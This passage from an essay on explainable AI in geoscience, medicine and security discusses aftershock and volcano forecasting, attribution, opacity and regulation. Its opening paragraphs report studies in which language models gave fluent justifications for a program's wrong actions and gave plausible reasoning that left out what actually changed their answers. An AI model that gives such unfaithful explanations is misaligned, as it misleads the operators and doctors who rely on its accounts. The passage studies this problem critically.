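In another test, the program had moved generation in the wrong direction although its own ranking favoured the opposite. The three language models each explained 20 such cases and justified the action in 80 to 95% of them. Raval and colleagues call these rates upper bounds because the instructions asked why the program had chosen the action, which presupposes a good reason, and told the language models to leave out the mathematics. They have not yet tried a neutral question, such as whether the action was consistent with the data. Even under normal conditions, explanations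 from the two language models with recorded scores reached only 66% and 78% on a combined measure of quality. Both models, GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus, date from 2024, and newer ones may do better.

A language model that explains its own answer has access to more of the relevant computation, but its explanation can still be unfaithful. Raval and colleagues cite experiments by Turpin and colleagues (2023), who altered questions in ways that affected the models' answers. The models gave plausible reasoning that did not mention the alterations.

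Raval and colleagues' study shows that fluent explanations can be wrong, but it did not test whether operators would believe them. Studies that did test people had mixed results. The written analyses in *From Text to Trust* made no significant difference, but analysts who used Microsoft's phishing agent were more accurate, perhaps because they could check its explanations against the emails. A grid operator who reads that demand is rising would need a second source of demand data to check this. Raval and colleagues suggest giving such data to the language model and asking it to point out any discrepancies, but they have not tested this.

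A fluent explanation could also make a shortcut harder to notice. If the pneumonia project had used a language model, a doctor might have asked why an asthmatic patient was at low risk. The model could have produced the true explanation that such patients usually get prompt intensive care and seldom die, and the doctor might then have sent the patient home.

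## Can a model that nobody understands contribute to science?

A model can contribute to science by predicting well, by showing that the data contain a signal, by suggesting a hypothesis or by explaining a mechanism. The scientific argument for explaining alerts is that a field learns little from a forecast if nobody can say what it is based on. Whether that is true depends on which contribution scientists want, because each requires them to know something different about the model.

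| Contribution | Example at a volcano | What scientists need to know |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting well | Alerts come before eruptions that were not in the training data | The model's record on new data |
| Showing that a signal exists | The tremor record contains some information about coming eruptions | That the model's success does not come from a shortcut or a faulty test |
| Suggesting a hypothesis | Bursts of tremor may come from rising gas | Which pattern the model uses, in terms a volcanologist can interpret |
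| Explaining a mechanism | Hot gas heats water beneath the vent until the rock gives way | What happens inside the volcano, which takes evidence from outside the model |

A team can measure how well a model predicts without understanding how it works. The team can also show that a signal exists, although a shortcut is easily mistaken for one, as happened with the COVID-19 networks. To form a hypothesis, however, someone must know what the model responds to. Even a transparent model cannot establish a mechanism on its own, because the pattern it uses may be a coincidence.

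### Predicting aftershocks with 13,451 parameters or with two

A large earthquake changes the stress in the surrounding rock, and aftershocks follow. Seismologists have reliable empirical laws for how quickly aftershocks die away, but they find it harder to forecast where aftershocks will occur. The most common physical criterion is the change in Coulomb failure stress:

$$\Delta CFS = \Delta\tau + \mu\,\Delta\sigma$$

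Here Δτ is the change in the stress that pushes the two sides of a fault past each other, Δσ is the change in the stress that pulls them apart, and μ is the friction between them. A positive result means the fault is closer to slipping. To calculate it, a seismologist has to assume which way the faults run.

In 2018, DeVries, Viégas and colleagues used a deep neural network that did not need this assumption (*Deep learning of aftershock patterns following large earthquakes*). They divided the rock around 118 large earthquakes into cubes five kilometres across and trained the network to predict which cubes would contain an aftershock within a year. The inputs for each cube were the absolute values of the six independent components of the stress change, and their negatives. The network had six layers of 50 units and 13,451 parameters, the numbers that training adjusts.

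On earthquakes held back from training, the network reached an AUC of 0.849. The Coulomb criterion reached 0.583, which is not much better than guessing. Both had a low PPV: aftershocks occurred in only 6% of the cubes that the network flagged and 3% of those that the Coulomb criterion flagged.

To find out what the network had learned, DeVries and colleagues then ran it on an idealised earthquake and compared its output with 40 known quantities. Three of these each accounted for more than 98% of the variation in the output: the maximum change in shear stress, the von Mises criterion (a measure of how strongly stress distorts the rock) and the sum of the absolute values of the six stress components. The network also gave high scores to rock within ten kilometres of the fault in every direction. That conflicts with the idea of stress shadows, areas beside a fault where the earthquake has lowered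 the stress, so aftershocks should be rare.

DeVries and colleagues report that the maximum change in shear stress alone has an AUC of about 0.847, only 0.002 lower than the network's. This explanation was so close to the network that it could have replaced it, which almost exactly fits Rudin's argument that a completely faithful explanation would make the original model unnecessary.

Mignan and Broccardo (2019) drew the same conclusion about the network in *One neuron is more informative than a deep neural network*. They replaced the network with logistic regression, which is equivalent to a network with a single unit.

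| Model | Inputs | Parameters fitted | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coulomb criterion | Stress change, with an assumed fault direction | None | 0.583 |
| Deep network | Twelve stress values | 13,451 | 0.849 |
| Logistic regression | Sum of the absolute stress components | 2 | 0.85 |
| Logistic regression | Distance from the rupture and average slip | 3 | 0.86 |

The last model does not use stress at all. Its formula is

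$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(10.18\,-\,2.32\log_{10} r\,+\,1.16\log_{10} d)}}$$

where r is the shortest distance from the cube to the rupture and d is the average distance the fault slipped, both in metres. At ten times the distance, the odds of an aftershock are about ten times lower. With ten times the slip, they are about three times higher. For an earthquake with one metre of slip, p is 71% at ten kilometres and 19% at a hundred. These figures are scores, not realistic probabilities, because the training data contained equal numbers of cubes with and without aftershocks. In the test, only 5.4% of the cubes with a score above 50% contained one.

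### What seismologists learned from the two models

The network drew attention to simple stress quantities that forecast aftershock locations much better than the Coulomb criterion. But according to Mignan and Broccardo, the team behind the network had already reported an AUC of about 0.85 for such quantities in 2017, without deep learning. The network therefore mainly confirmed an earlier result.

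The simpler model did not reveal a new pattern either. *Forecasting aftershocks* (Mignan, 2019) explains that seismologists already accepted that aftershocks become rarer with distance from the rupture. They learned that this pattern was enough to match the network. Mignan also suggests why the Coulomb criterion did so badly. If the earthquake relieved all the stress that had built up in the region, the calculated Coulomb stress would be positive all around the fault, and the criterion might also score about 0.85. He calls this speculation, but seismologists could test it by redoing the calculation.

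Critics also questioned the original test. *Stand Up for Best Practices*, published in Towards Data Science, alleges data leakage, meaning that information about the test cases was available during training. *Nature* declined to correct the paper on the grounds that its main purpose was insight into nature. According to Synced (2019), DeVries and her co-author Brendan Meade likewise replied that they had set out "to gain some insight into aftershock location patterns" and had succeeded.

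Leakage would weaken the evidence that the network predicts well more than the evidence that it found a signal. A formula with two parameters did as well as the network and can memorise almost nothing about particular earthquakes, so the signal is probably real. The evidence that the network provided a new insight is weaker, because the simple quantities had done equally well before anyone trained it.

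An opaque model can also be informative when it fails to improve on a simple one. The network could represent very complicated combinations of stresses, yet it did barely better than a single number. This suggests that these data contain little more information about where aftershocks occur, or that errors in the stress estimates hide it. Mignan and Broccardo think errors are the more likely explanation, because seismologists don't measure the stress directly but calculate it from a reconstruction of how the fault slipped and from assumptions about the rock.

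*Evaluating Neural Probabilistic Forecasts of Sparse Earthquake Counts* (2026) forecasts the weekly number of earthquakes in each cell of a map. Its neural network beat a linear model, but the advantage disappeared once the linear model had a separate constant for each cell to account for how active that place usually is. Before crediting a network with a discovery about the Earth, a team should check whether a simple model that includes the known patterns does as well.

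Simple models are not always sufficient. Mignan and Broccardo (2020), in *Neural Network Applications in Earthquake Prediction (1994-2019)*, recommend them at the present stage of research because earthquake catalogues are tables with few features, but note that the empirical laws these models reproduce are very poor at predicting large earthquakes. An interpretable model can clarify what seismologists know, but it can't supply information that the catalogue lacks.

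### From a four-hour cycle to a hypothesis about Whakaari

At Whakaari, the inputs themselves suggested a physical hypothesis. Dempsey and colleagues looked for features that differed before eruptions by comparing 48-hour windows of the tremor record, with a new window starting every 12 hours. They tested 706 features at a 5% significance level, so about 35 would pass by chance even if none were related to eruptions. The team therefore also corrected for false discoveries.

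One of the most notable features was the strength of the four-hour cycle in the tremor. Since the feature had a clear meaning, the volcanologists could return to the original record and see what had caused the high values. They found that strong bursts of tremor, lasting about four hours and overlaid with a 40-minute oscillation, had preceded the 2019 eruption and both 2013 eruptive periods. Earlier research had linked such signals to gas building up and escaping in the hot, water-filled rock beneath volcanoes.

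The team attributed the bursts to rising magma and the hot fluids it releases. In Eos' *Can Volcano Forecasting Make Visiting Whakaari Safe Again*, Dempsey describes the result as a pressure cooker, with hot gas heating the groundwater until the volcano explodes. Signs of magma near the surface support this account. A lava dome appeared after the 2012 eruption, the volcano gave off a lot of sulphur dioxide after the 2013 and 2019 eruptions, and observers saw lava after the 2019 eruption.

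The team tested each feature against the eruptions before training the hundred decision trees, so nobody had to understand the trees to form this hypothesis. If the team had instead trained a neural network on the raw ground motion, it would have needed a post-hoc explanation to find the pattern, and that explanation might not have accurately reflected how the network worked. But a search through named features can find only patterns that somebody has thought to compute. A signal that develops over several weeks, such as the one that volcanologists link to a seal forming under the vent, would not fit in a 48-hour window.

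The four-hour and 40-minute cycles were much weaker before the April 2016 eruption, which the model missed. A separate study of the rock thrown out in that eruption found minerals that had sealed the shallow vent, but no fresh magma. Dempsey and colleagues conclude that trapped water exploded without any new fluid arriving from below. Weaker cycles before this kind of eruption are what we would expect if the bursts come from magmatic fluid.

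This is encouraging, but the team already knew about the missing signal when it proposed the explanation. The evidence is also closer to five independent cases than to twenty, because each eruption has only about four windows labelled as coming before it, and neighbouring windows share three quarters of their data. Dempsey and colleagues warn that adjusting a method to fit past events has produced false precursors in other fields, such as an acceleration in seismic activity that researchers once believed came before large earthquakes.

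Other patterns can fit the 2019 eruption. *Accurate hindcasting of explosive eruptions at Whakaari, New Zealand* describes bands of tremor that came closer together in the weeks beforehand. Extending this trend until the gap reached zero, using data available at least a week before the eruption, gave an eruption time accurate to within 10.2 hours. But the researchers did this calculation after the eruption, when they already knew when it had happened. Both patterns may be real, since they cover different periods, and only future eruptions can show which is reliable.

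### What the live test could and could not show

Dempsey's team ran the original system live for 18 months, from February 2020 to August 2021. It issued three alerts, all false, or two a year. No eruption occurred, so the test could not measure the hit rate. In the replay of old records, the system had produced 53 false alerts in nine years, equivalent to about nine in 18 months. The live rate was lower, but the period was too short and too unusual to give a dependable long-term rate.

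Earthquakes caused or contributed to all three false alerts. The first came during a series of earthquakes about 85 kilometres north of the island, and the second followed another earthquake in the same series. The third followed three very large earthquakes in March 2021, two of them about 900 kilometres away. The shaking raised the tremor readings, and the software had no information about where the shaking came from. The score took hours to reach the threshold, so scientists had time to identify the cause from the seismic record and the earthquake catalogue.

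The team then added a filter that removes short bursts of shaking typical of earthquakes, and changed other parts of the data processing. In a replay, the improved version issued none of the three false alerts. With a threshold of 0.88, chosen using data from before the December 2019 eruption, its warnings were in force for 124 days out of nearly nine years and covered five of the six eruptions. The chance of an eruption in a 48-hour period was 8.1% during a warning, about 126 times the 0.064% chance at other times.

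These figures are evidence that the tremor contains a signal the system can use to predict eruptions. They are much weaker evidence for the pressure-cooker hypothesis, because the system would perform equally well if something else caused both the bursts and the eruptions. No eruption occurred during the live test, so it could not test the hypothesis. A better test would be to measure gas continuously near the vent and see whether gas output changes when a four-hour burst begins. Dempsey and colleagues suggest adding such measurements to improve the forecasts, and the same data could help establish the cause.

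### Why an attribution does not establish a cause

A feature attribution describes an association that the model uses. The association may exist because one thing causes the other, because both have a common cause, or by coincidence. Suppose that high gas pressure beneath a volcano causes both tremor and eruptions, and that tremor has no effect of its own. In 1,000 invented periods, the eruptions might fall like this:

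| | With strong tremor | Without strong tremor |
|---|---|---|
| High pressure | 45 eruptions in 90 periods | 5 eruptions in 10 periods |
| Normal pressure | 0 in 90 | 0 in 810 |
| All periods | 45 in 180 (25%) | 5 in 820 (0.6%) |

A model that has only tremor data would correctly give a higher score when tremor is strong, and an attribution would correctly trace a high score entirely to tremor. Yet at high pressure, an eruption is 50% likely with or without tremor. A scientist who concluded that shaking triggers eruptions would be wrong, even though the model predicts well and the attribution is faithful. Changing the tremor value in the software would change the score, but this shows only how the model behaves.

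The aftershock models raise the same problem with real data. An attribution for the deep network can assign importance only to stress, because all twelve inputs are stress values, while an attribution for the formula can assign it only to distance and slip. Both attributions could be completely faithful, and the models are about equally accurate, so neither accuracy nor attribution can show whether stress causes the pattern. Stress changes are generally larger near the fault, so distance can stand in for them.

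Even a well-established pattern can have an uncertain cause. Mignan and Broccardo cite two papers that disagree about whether the decline of aftershocks with distance is evidence for dynamic triggering, in which passing seismic waves set off the aftershocks. To tell the possible causes apart, seismologists need places where the competing explanations make different predictions. In a stress shadow, for example, the rock is close to the rupture but the Coulomb stress has fallen. If aftershocks are common there, distance has an effect that this version of the stress theory does not explain.

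Attributions can also be unstable. *Prototype-Based Methods in Explainable AI and Emerging Opportunities in the Geosciences* (2024) cites studies in which post-hoc methods gave different explanations when the input data changed, and recommends rigorous testing before geoscientists use explanations to draw scientific conclusions. A method that passes such tests, or does well on benchmarks with known answers, is more likely to describe the model accurately, but the scientist still has to find out whether the pattern the model uses reflects a cause.

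### Weather forecasts without a stated mechanism

Machine-learned weather models can be useful without a stated mechanism. The Artificial Intelligence Forecasting System (AIFS), which ECMWF runs alongside its physics-based model, learned from weather data going back to 1979. Florence Rabier, the centre's director-general, says that it can outperform the best physics-based models in some areas, such as predicting tropical cyclone tracks. Jesper Dramsch, a machine-learning specialist at the centre, says that such models rely on correlations and have not explicitly learned physics.

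This contributes to prediction, and it also shows that past weather is regular enough for a model to forecast cyclone tracks without being given the laws of motion. The lack of a stated mechanism matters less in meteorology than it would in volcanology, because meteorologists know the main physical laws that govern the atmosphere and can use models based on them to investigate why a storm forms. Volcanologists at Whakaari have no comparably complete physical model.

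A model can score well on average and still produce physically poor forecasts. Suppose a storm will lower the air pressure by 60 units at one of two equally likely places. A forecast that picks one place at random will be exactly right half the time. The other half, it will be wrong by 60 units at both places, which gives a total squared error of 7,200, so its average squared error is 3,600. A forecast of a 30-unit drop at both places always has a squared error of 1,800. A model trained to minimise squared error will therefore forecast a weak storm at both places, which cannot happen.

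ECMWF describes similar behaviour in real forecasts. Early machine-learning models predicted the location of tropical cyclone Freddy well but not its peak pressures, and ECMWF traces this to how such models are trained. Its scientists therefore also measure a forecast's activity, roughly how much its weather varies, and compare it with that of the physics-based model. They found the problem by checking the forecasts against their knowledge of real weather, and did not need an attribution.

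ECMWF's scientists also examine how variables such as humidity and temperature influence each other in the forecasts, and what happens when a type of observation is missing. Dramsch reports that the results can remain robust when some observations are lost or deteriorate. These tests can reveal a weakness in the system or an unexpected relationship for meteorologists to study. Because the tests show how the system responds to changes in its inputs, the relationship would need testing against the atmosphere before it counted as a physical finding.

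### How often do geoscientists explain their models?

Dramsch and colleagues argued for wider use of explainable AI in a 2025 article in *Nature Geoscience*. According to ECMWF's summary, they say explanations can build trust, expose errors and improve scientists' understanding of natural processes. They also recommend that funders and reviewers ask for explanations, and that geoscientists work with AI specialists to produce them.

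For the article, the team surveyed researchers who had worked on AI projects for a United Nations group on natural disasters. According to Fraunhofer HHI (2025), a German research institute whose staff took part, respondents wanted explanations to build trust, learn from their data and make their systems more efficient. Most also used explanations to analyse the processes underlying their models. Those who did not use them mentioned the effort, time and resources required. ECMWF adds that people working on natural hazards prioritised explanations only when paying customers or funders required them.

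The survey records researchers' stated reasons for using explanations, but not whether the explanations led to discoveries. All the participants came from projects selected by one group, so they may not represent geoscientists in general. Still, their answers suggest that many researchers see explanation as useful but optional, which is hard to reconcile with the view that a model is scientifically worthless without it.

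The article's count of papers also supports this: 6.1% mentioned explainable AI, compared with 25.5% that mentioned AI. If both percentages refer to the same set of papers, there was about one mention of explainable AI for every four of AI. However, these figures should be read with caution because another count is far lower. Fraunhofer HHI says that the team analysed 2.3 million abstracts from 2007 to 2022, and 6.1% of those would be about 140,000 papers. *Applications of Explainable artificial intelligence in Earth system science* (2024), a systematic review covering nearly the same years, found only 285. The two counts must have used very different definitions or sets of papers.

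The review found a marked rise in such papers from 2021. Only 11.2% of the studies used inherently interpretable models, and most of the rest explained an opaque model afterwards. Geoscientists were therefore mostly using explanations that they would have to check for faithfulness to the model. Neither count shows how many of the papers compared the opaque model with a simple one, as Mignan and Broccardo did.

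### Is opacity the real obstacle to understanding?

Philosophers disagree about whether scientists can understand a phenomenon by using a model they do not understand. Sullivan argues in *Understanding from Machine Learning Models* that they can. In her view, the main obstacle is link uncertainty, a lack of evidence connecting the model to the phenomenon, rather than opacity itself.

Sullivan's main example is the economist Thomas Schelling's simple model of segregation. Two kinds of coin, representing people of two races, lie on a checkerboard. A coin moves to the nearest empty square if more than 70% of its neighbours are of the other kind. A coin with eight neighbours therefore stays if five are of the other kind and moves if six are. After enough moves the board becomes segregated, even though the rule lets a coin stay where most of its neighbours are of the other kind.

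Schelling's model is easy to follow, but by itself it shows only how segregation could arise. To explain segregation in a real city, researchers need evidence that people there have the preferences the model assumes and move because of them. Sullivan reports that later studies provided some limited evidence of this. Researchers don't need to know the details of the program that moves the coins, because many different programs would give the same result. Schelling's model was transparent but had high link uncertainty, and Sullivan argues that an opaque model with strong supporting evidence can be in a better position to explain a phenomenon.

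The aftershock case supports Sullivan on this point. Replacing 13,451 parameters with three made the model easy to understand but did not show what causes aftershocks. Both versions need the same further evidence about stress and distance. At Whakaari, too, the main obstacle is the small number of eruptions and the lack of continuous gas data, which reading all hundred decision trees would not fix.

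Critics reply that this works only for a weak kind of understanding. Knowing that tremor carries information about eruptions is a gain, but to explain why an eruption happened, scientists need to know which relationship the model has captured. The Whakaari case partly supports this objection. The gas measurements and lava sightings became evidence for a particular hypothesis only after the team knew the relevant pattern was a four-hour burst. If the model had produced only a score, nobody would have known which link to investigate.

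Sullivan's later work is compatible with this reply. It says that the higher-level features a model relies on are what matter, not the inner details of how it works. The four-hour cycle is such a feature, and the exact branches of each tree are inner details. On this reading, scientists need to know something about why a model produces its outputs, but they need much less than a complete account of its calculation.

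In *Uncertainties about Link Uncertainty*, Jensen (2026) questions Sullivan's comparison of machine-learning models with simple models like Schelling's, and treats them instead as phenomenological models, which describe a regularity without giving its mechanism. The long-established law for how aftershocks die away over time is one such model, and Mignan and Broccardo's formula is another. Science has long used such laws, so the absence of a mechanism is no reason to reject a machine-learning model. But a seismologist can write down a two-parameter law, compare it with other laws and try to derive it from physics, which is much harder to do with a network of 13,451 parameters.

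*Deep Learning Opacity in Scientific Discovery* (Duede, 2022) defends opaque models by separating discovery from justification. Scientists can get an idea from any source, including an opaque model, if they then justify it by other means. In Duede's example, mathematicians suspected that a knot's geometry was related to an algebraic property called its signature, but had only a vague idea how. They trained a neural network to predict the signature from geometric measurements. It was right about 78% of the time, compared with 25% by chance, so a connection probably existed.

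The mathematicians then measured how sensitive the network was to each input and found that three quantities mattered most. They combined these into a new quantity, the natural slope, and conjectured how it was related to the signature. A proof of such a conjecture does not depend on the network's accuracy or on how it works. Misleading sensitivity measurements would have wasted the mathematicians' time, but could not have led them to prove a false result.

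Whakaari fits this account well, except that its justification will remain a matter of degree. The feature search suggested a hypothesis, and independent evidence from gas, lava and rock supports it, but geologists cannot prove it as mathematicians prove a theorem. The aftershock network fits less well. It could have led seismologists to look at simple stress quantities, but its creators had already tested several of them the year before.

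The knot example also shows that discovery often needs more than a prediction. The mathematicians could infer from the network's accuracy that there was something to find, but they needed the sensitivity measurements to know where to look. Creel (2020), whom Duede quotes as an opponent, argues that scientists need transparency both to explain phenomena and to detect artefacts, which are false patterns produced by the method or the data. Duede shows that a proof can make transparency unnecessary. Nobody can offer a proof in the earth sciences, so Creel's concern about artefacts is harder to dismiss there, as the earthquakes that set off the Whakaari system show.

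Duede accepts that opacity is a problem when people treat a model's output itself as scientific knowledge or base a high-stakes decision on it. The opacity of the Whakaari score can therefore be harmless when a volcanologist uses the score as a source of ideas, but a problem when an official uses it to decide whether to close the island. Sullivan (2022) similarly argues in *Inductive Risk, Understanding, and Opaque Machine Learning Models* that when a mistake would do more harm, scientists need stronger evidence linking the model to the world and more transparency about the model.

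## When is it acceptable to act on an unexplained alert?

High-stakes decisions may call for more transparency, but an operator who waits for an explanation can lose the time to respond that the alert was meant to provide. Some philosophers also think a good track record can justify acting on a system nobody understands, and that doctors have long worked this way.

### Treatments that work for unknown reasons

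In a 2019 article on black-box medical decisions, the philosopher Alex John London argued that hospitals should ask whether researchers have rigorously tested an AI system for the task at hand, and care less about whether anyone can follow its reasoning. Doctors prescribed aspirin for about seventy years before anyone knew how it relieved pain, and they still prescribe lithium for bipolar disorder though researchers haven't settled how it works. Evidence that patients get better justifies both treatments.

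A convincing mechanism can also mislead. In the 1980s, doctors gave some heart attack survivors drugs that suppressed irregular heartbeats, because these can precede sudden death. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial then found that patients on two of these drugs died more often than patients on a placebo. The drugs did suppress the irregular heartbeats, so a doctor who asked only for an explanation would have received a convincing one.

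The comparison with drugs sets a high standard for alerts. A drug trial measures what happens to patients who take the drug, whereas most tests of alerting systems measure only whether alerts coincide with events in old records. The pneumonia models that rated asthmatic patients as low-risk did well on such records, but acting on those ratings would have been dangerous. An experiment like the one with the CoMET display, which compared patients in beds with and without the display, is closer to a drug trial.

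Zerilli and colleagues (2019) examine a related argument, that critics hold machines to a higher standard than people. Hatherley and colleagues cite this work for the comparison between post-hoc explanations and the reasons human experts give. Nobody can trace a diagnosis through a doctor's brain. If a doctor will see a patient because an experienced nurse says something is wrong, it seems inconsistent to ignore an equally accurate alert because it came without reasons.

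### Security analysts who were right but could not say why

Moosmann, Pekaric and Apruzzese (2026) measured how often professionals can justify their verdicts in *Can SOC Operators Explain their Decisions while Triaging Alarms?* They gave 12 analysts at one European security operations centre six cases from the centre's own records, which together contained 24 alerts and more than 30,000 logged events. The analysts had their usual tools and 30 minutes to decide whether each case was a true or false alarm and to write down why.

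The verdict was correct in 60 of the 72 decisions (83%), but the analyst gave a valid reason in only 22 of those 60 (31% of all decisions). In another 35 the reason was wrong or vague, and in the remaining three the analyst gave no reason.

The gap was widest when a software developer's ordinary activity had triggered alerts. Eleven analysts recognised the false alarm, but only one could explain why it was false, and some said it simply felt normal. They did better when a single record was enough to explain the alerts. In a case caused by a scheduled security scan, all 12 were right and eight gave a valid reason, because the centre's equipment database identified the scanner.

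Correct verdicts without reasons could come from expertise that is hard to put into words, or just from expecting most alarms to be false. The paper lists four of the six cases as false alarms, so an analyst who called every case false would have been right 67% of the time. The participants did not do that, since they recognised the two true alarms in 19 of 24 decisions. But a footnote calls one of the four listed false alarms a true alarm. If the footnote is right, the share of correct verdicts falls to 75%.

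The share of valid reasons may understate what the analysts knew. They had about five minutes per case, could not consult colleagues and may have had little practice at writing explanations. Reviewers also rejected answers such as "this is suspicious" because such answers would not help another analyst. Neither experience nor confidence reliably predicted who explained well. The three strongest participants cross-checked several log fields against the equipment database.

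The centre used no AI and its alarms came from fixed rules, so the study offers no direct evidence about opaque models. It does support the claim of a double standard, because the centre already depends on verdicts that its analysts often cannot justify. Moosmann and colleagues regard this as a weakness to correct, since analysts on the next shift, incident reports and audits all need reasons. A centre could therefore remove the double standard by requiring analysts to explain their verdicts better, rather than by requiring less explanation from its software.

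There are also good reasons to treat people and software differently. A colleague can question an analyst, who can then look again and may know facts missing from the data. One analyst's blind spot affects only that analyst's cases, while a flaw in a widely used model can produce the same error at every hospital or company that runs it.

### What a good record cannot tell an operator

Proven average performance does not show which individual alerts are wrong, which is the usual objection to London's argument. Evidence about drugs has the same limit. A doctor who prescribes lithium doesn't know whether the patient will respond, but prescribes it because the expected benefit is large enough. For the same reason, an operator can act on an unexplained alert if its positive predictive value (the share of such alerts that are correct) is above the decision threshold.

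The reply has more force when the operator has evidence of their own. Hatherley and colleagues describe three problems that the philosopher Maya Krishnan distinguishes in the debate over opaque medical systems. Clinicians may lack justification for accepting an output, they may be unable to detect bias or spurious reasoning behind it, and they may have no rational way to resolve a disagreement with it. Durán and Jongsma (2021) argue that information about a system's reliability can help clinicians justify accepting or overriding its outputs. An overall accuracy figure is much less help with a disagreement, as these invented figures for 100 alerts show:

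| Doctor's first impression | Alerts | True alerts | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|
| The patient looks septic | 50 | 35 | 70% |
| The patient looks well | 50 | 5 | 10% |
| All patients | 100 | 40 | 40% |

A doctor who thinks the patient looks well and relies on the overall PPV of 40% would overestimate the chance of sepsis by a factor of four, because the PPV for such patients is 10%. A hospital could calculate this lower figure without examining how the model works, by recording doctors' first impressions and following up the patients whose alerts they dismissed. Doctors would then know how much weight to give an alert that conflicts with their own judgement, even though the alert itself would remain unexplained.

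A system's track record can also become unreliable when conditions change. Suppose a system detects 80% of events and raises a false alert in 5% of uneventful cases. On a ward where 2.5% of patients develop sepsis, 10,000 patients produce 200 true alerts and about 488 false ones, a PPV of 29%. If a miss is four times as harmful as an unnecessary response, staff should respond when the PPV is above 20%, as it is here. On a ward where half as many patients develop sepsis, the same system produces 100 true alerts and about 494 false ones. The PPV falls to 17%, so a response is no longer worthwhile unless staff have other evidence of sepsis.

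In this example, the model is no worse at its task, and the hospital would find the change by counting how many alerts are true. A changed sensor or a new way of keeping records could do more damage, because it might also change the hit rate and false-alert rate. Drugs are less prone to this problem, although their effects can also differ between groups of patients.

The more often events happen, the sooner a team can discover that a system's record no longer holds. A large hospital may see enough sepsis cases to notice within months, but the 18-month live test at Whakaari included no eruptions. London's argument is therefore strongest for common events whose outcomes people can verify. For rare disasters, there may never be a record good enough to replace an understanding of what the system responds to.

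### When there is time to check

Operators often have a choice between acting at once and checking first. Let p be the probability that the alert is true, C_false the cost of an unnecessary response, K the cost of the check, and D the extra harm that the delay does if the event is real. If the check settles the matter, checking first is better when

$$K + p \times D < (1-p) \times C_{\text{false}}$$

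Suppose an alert has a 30% chance of being correct, and that on a common scale of harm an unnecessary response counts as 1 and a check as 0.05. If a ten-minute delay in treating sepsis adds 0.1, checking first has an expected harm of 0.08, compared with 0.70 for treating at once. For a pilot, a delay could cause a collision. If that harm is 1,000, checking first has an expected harm of about 300, so the pilot should act immediately. Reading an explanation also adds to the delay.

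The situations in which operators receive alerts differ in more than time:

| Alert | Time to respond | Unnecessary response | Can people reverse it? | Independent data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earthquake early warning | Usually seconds | People take cover and trains brake | Yes, within minutes | Almost none in time |
| Aircraft collision avoidance | Less than a minute | A short climb or descent | Yes, within minutes | Radar and a view from the cockpit, both fallible |
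| Sepsis | Minutes to hours | Tests, then perhaps antibiotics and fluids | Partly: staff can stop treatment, but side effects may remain | Examination, repeated readings, blood tests |
| Volcanic eruption | Hours to weeks, sometimes less | People leave their homes and work | Partly: they can return, but not recover lost income | Gas, ground movement, other seismic stations |

An earthquake warning works because the first, weaker seismic waves travel faster than the waves that do most of the damage. If the damaging waves take 20 seconds to reach a city and the system needs eight seconds to detect the earthquake and send an alert, people there have 12 seconds. They don't have time to study an explanation, but they can practise taking cover beforehand. The explanation is valuable later, when engineers examine errors. In January 2018, for example, Japan's system issued a false warning because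 its software mistook two small, nearly simultaneous earthquakes in distant places for one large one.

Pilots must follow a collision-avoidance system's instruction without stopping to judge it, because the delay can make the instruction dangerous. The systems on two aircraft coordinate their instructions so that one pilot climbs and the other descends. Over Überlingen in Germany in 2002, the crew of a passenger jet followed an air traffic controller's instruction to descend despite their own system's instruction to climb. The other aircraft was also descending, as its system had instructed, and the collision killed 71 people. Pilots therefore need to understand before the flight what the system can do and why they must follow it, and to practise the response in a simulator.

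In both cases, acting without an explanation is also acceptable because an unnecessary response does little harm and people can quickly reverse it. Short notice alone would not justify it. Suppose a hospital's security system detects what may be a spreading attack and can cut off the whole network. Waiting could let the attack spread, but a needless shutdown could delay treatment. The hospital should plan a smaller response in advance, such as isolating one computer while an analyst investigates.

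Operators can often divide the response to a sepsis alert in a similar way. A nurse needs no explanation to look at the patient and repeat a blood pressure reading, since this takes minutes and does almost no harm. Antibiotics and large volumes of fluid require more evidence. For patients with possible sepsis but no shock, the Surviving Sepsis Campaign's 2021 guidelines suggest a rapid investigation and, if the concern persists, antibiotics within three hours. If the patient is in shock, they recommend antibiotics immediately, ideally within an hour.

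Evacuation is the most disruptive response to an alert. In 1976, the authorities on Guadeloupe moved about 70,000 people away from the volcano La Soufrière for months, and the large eruption they feared did not come. Before a decision like that, officials should check an alert against gas and ground movement measurements and the judgement of volcanologists, and find out what raised the score. Keeping tourists off Whakaari for two days is far less disruptive, so an unexplained alert could justify it. The 17 hours of warning in the test on the 2019 eruption would have been enough time to suspend visits and then investigate.

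### What US guidance asks of medical alerts

In the United States, software that supports clinical decisions is not legally a medical device if it meets four criteria. The FDA's current guidance is *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026). *2026 FDA Guidance* (2026), a transcript by the consultancy Innolitics, reproduces the 29 January version, which replaced one issued on 6 January.

The fourth criterion requires that the software enable health professionals to "independently review the basis" for its recommendations, so that they do not rely primarily on the software when making a decision about a patient. The FDA recommends that developers meet this criterion by describing the intended use, the inputs, how they built and tested the algorithm, and the data they used. The output should also include relevant information about the individual patient and any problems such as missing or corrupted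 readings.

In one of the FDA's examples, a program suggests follow-up options after a mammogram. Its developers trained it on 100,000 cases from ten clinics, and doctors have plenty of time to review its advice. But accuracy figures and a large dataset aren't enough to meet the criterion. The program fails because doctors can't tell which information it used, whether the training and test data were independent, or which variables mattered most for the recommendation.

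The FDA considers that software for urgent decisions cannot meet the fourth criterion, because a professional is unlikely to have time to review the basis for its recommendations. It adds that urgency increases automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on an automated suggestion. It therefore classifies software that alerts staff to sepsis or stroke as a device, along with software that uses hourly pulse and oxygen readings to warn that a patient is deteriorating, however well the software explains its alerts.

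Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) points out that the FDA still has not defined "time critical". In the FDA's examples, software that predicts cardiovascular events from ordinary medical information can escape enforcement of the device rules, but not if it predicts an event within the next 24 hours. A warning that a patient may develop sepsis in four hours would therefore probably count as time critical, even though a nurse would have time to repeat some readings.

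The guidance does not prohibit opaque models or require a sepsis alert to come with an explanation. Software that fails the criterion remains subject to regulation as a device. This partly follows London's reasoning, since it emphasizes examining the system before use when operators have little time to examine each alert. But FDA clearance does not necessarily require a trial showing that patients do better, so the evidence behind it can fall short of what his comparison with drugs suggests. The guidance is not binding, although the criteria come from a statute.

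### What the EU's AI Act asks

The European Union's AI Act sets requirements for systems it classes as high-risk. Under the European Commission's *Article 13*, these systems must be transparent enough for deployers, the organisations that use them, to interpret their output and use it appropriately. The instructions for each system must state its purpose, its accuracy and the known circumstances that could reduce that accuracy.

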